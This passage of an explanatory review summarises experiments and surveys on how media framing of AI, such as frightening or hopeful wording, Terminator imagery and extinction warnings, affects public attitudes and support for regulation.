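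The researchers then measured support for developing AI, funding research on it and not banning it, on a scale from 0 to 4. Average support was 2.59 among people who had read the hopeful sentence, 2.41 among those who had read the frightening one, and 2.50 among those who had read neither. The difference between the hopeful and frightening groups was statistically significant but small. Neither group differed clearly from the people who had read neither sentence, so the experiment does not show that the frightening sentence on its own reduced support.

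Single words may matter even less. Critics of phrases such as "going rogue" assume that describing AI in human terms affects what readers believe. Hou and colleagues tested a related idea with the other 718 people in their experiment. They edited the same explanatory articles to say either that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do" or that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

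Overall, the two versions had much the same effect on people's views, including their views on loss of control. But this result also draws on articles about recommendation systems, software that suggests films or products and that few people expect to escape human control. For language models alone, the result on loss of control was inconclusive. Hou and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Inie and others, in which describing an AI system in human terms made no difference to how much people trusted it.

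The experiment therefore gives some support to those who thought the Associated Press was wrong to worry about verbs such as "think" and "understand". It does not settle the argument over "rogue", because Hou and colleagues chose neutral articles explaining how a technology works, not reports of a dramatic event such as the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody appears to have tested whether readers assign blame differently when otherwise identical stories say "OpenAI's hack" or "rogue AI agents".

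### Do frightening messages increase support for regulation?

Nature's editors feared that talk of an all-powerful machine would weaken the case for regulation. Hoes and Gilardi asked about support for AI policies in their second experiment, but their article concentrates on beliefs about risk. The closest published evidence is about AI's effect on the environment. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave people positive or negative messages on that subject, and found that negative messages increased support for regulation while positive ones reduced it. Whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist made little difference.

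It is unclear whether warnings of extinction work the same way. Environmental damage is a familiar problem with known remedies, such as limits on energy use, but someone who expects a superhuman machine to escape all control may doubt that any law would help.

Campaigners have tested which warnings people find most motivating. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and people picked the most and least compelling.

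Messages about jobs ranked first, messages about children also did well, and messages about existential risk ranked last. The ranking varied somewhat by age, and existential risk came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The researchers suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast technology can improve, and respond more to dangers they can connect with their own lives. They drew these explanations from earlier psychological research and did not check them in the message test.

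A forced choice measures which message people prefer, not how much any message affects them. Even if all 18 messages would persuade many people to sign a petition, one theme would still come last. The test also recorded what people found compelling in a survey, not whether they later signed anything or contacted a politician. Each theme had only three messages, so a single odd one could lower the score for the whole theme. This happened with mental health, where a message about an AI therapist that made someone "doubt what's even real anymore" scored badly enough to pull down the theme's average.

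The researchers work in advocacy, two at the Seismic Foundation, one at the campaign agency Blue State and one at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They want to mobilise the public to demand stronger AI policy, and the result supports their recommended strategy of talking about jobs and children. But they have no obvious motive to make extinction look unimportant, because they consider it a real danger and want rules that would reduce it.

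The article also compares Google searches in the years after ChatGPT's launch. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the open letters of 2023, and searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported that a teenager had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. A specific present harm seems to have attracted far more public interest than years of warnings about the future. At least for the period before the summer of 2026, this is hard to reconcile with the idea that talk of extinction distracts the public from other dangers.

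### Do films shape what people expect?

Journalists have compared AI to Skynet and HAL for decades, and many researchers think that films have left the public with the wrong fears. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 academics who study AI and its future. The academics complained that the best-known stories present AI as either a threat or a miracle cure, and distract people from what the technology can really do. The interviews are good evidence of what these academics believe, but they contain no evidence about viewers.

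*Scary Robots*, a survey published in 2019 by Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal, asked the British public how they felt about eight common ideas about the future of AI, four hopeful and four fearful. Only two, that AI would make life easier and that it would help people live longer, produced more excitement than concern. The idea that AI would become more powerful than people was among the best known.

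Those ideas are also common in science fiction, but the survey cannot show that people got them there. Someone could have learned about a machine takeover from a newspaper, a friend or a Stephen Hawking interview. Existing anxiety about technology may also make people more inclined to watch films about it.

An experiment avoids this problem because the researchers decide who sees what. Besides varying the sentence about AI, Bingaman and colleagues showed some people pictures of a Terminator robot, the Skynet logo and Ultron, a villainous AI from the *Avengers* films. Others saw friendly robots, familiar products such as Amazon's Alexa, or no pictures. On average, the pictures made no clear difference to support for AI.

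The combination of pictures and words did have an effect. Support was lowest (2.22 out of 4) among people who saw the film villains with the frightening sentence, and highest (2.70) among those who saw Alexa and Siri with the hopeful one. A picture of Skynet may therefore reinforce a warning in the accompanying text, even if the picture isn't persuasive by itself. That would matter for newspapers, which often illustrate warnings about AI with a picture of the Terminator. However, the effect was small, and only about 120 people saw each of the 16 combinations.

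Looking at a picture for a few seconds is also different from watching a two-hour film or growing up with the *Terminator* series. People who already knew Skynet had formed their impressions years earlier, and the picture could only remind them of it. None of these studies showed people a whole film and then measured their beliefs about real AI.

Films could make people less worried. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that *The Matrix* and *The Terminator* help audiences imagine losing control of AI, but also make the idea seem to belong with superhero villains rather than serious politics. If films frighten some people and encourage others to dismiss the danger, a study that reported only the average could find no effect even though both reactions were strong.

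### Following real audiences

The closest thing to a study of real audiences over time is *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022), by some of the researchers who ran the picture experiment. They surveyed a national panel of Americans in March 2020 and again by early October, so they could examine how each person's attitude had changed, as well as whether people who followed technology news differed from people who did not.

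In one study, how much people followed technology news predicted a change in their support for AI. The researchers had expected people who followed it more to become more supportive, because 55% of coverage at the time presented AI as progress and 33% presented it as a danger out of control. Watching science fiction was related to changes in support only in combination with other habits, such as following technology news or talking about technology. When people described AI in their own words, some mentioned science fiction, and those who followed technology news were more likely to mention both the promise and the dangers of AI.

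Surveying the same people twice makes it less likely that their earlier attitudes explain the result, but it does not prove that the news changed their minds. People who follow technology news may also try new products sooner or work in jobs where AI is useful, and those experiences could have changed their attitudes instead. The panel also measured general support for AI, not the belief that people might lose control of it, and it ended two years before ChatGPT was released.

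We found no study that tracked fear of losing control of AI in the same news audience over time, either before or during the surge of 2026. Repeated polls are a poor substitute because they show whether the public as a whole changed, but not whether people who saw the coverage changed more than people who missed it.

A better study would question a panel of people every few weeks and record what they read and watch, since people remember their own news habits badly. To separate cause from correlation, researchers could pay a randomly chosen half of the panel to follow AI news for a month. If that half became more worried about losing control of AI than the other half, the news would be the likely reason. Researchers could also test the distraction hypothesis over a realistic period by checking whether the people paid to follow AI news became less concerned about bias, fraud and lost jobs.
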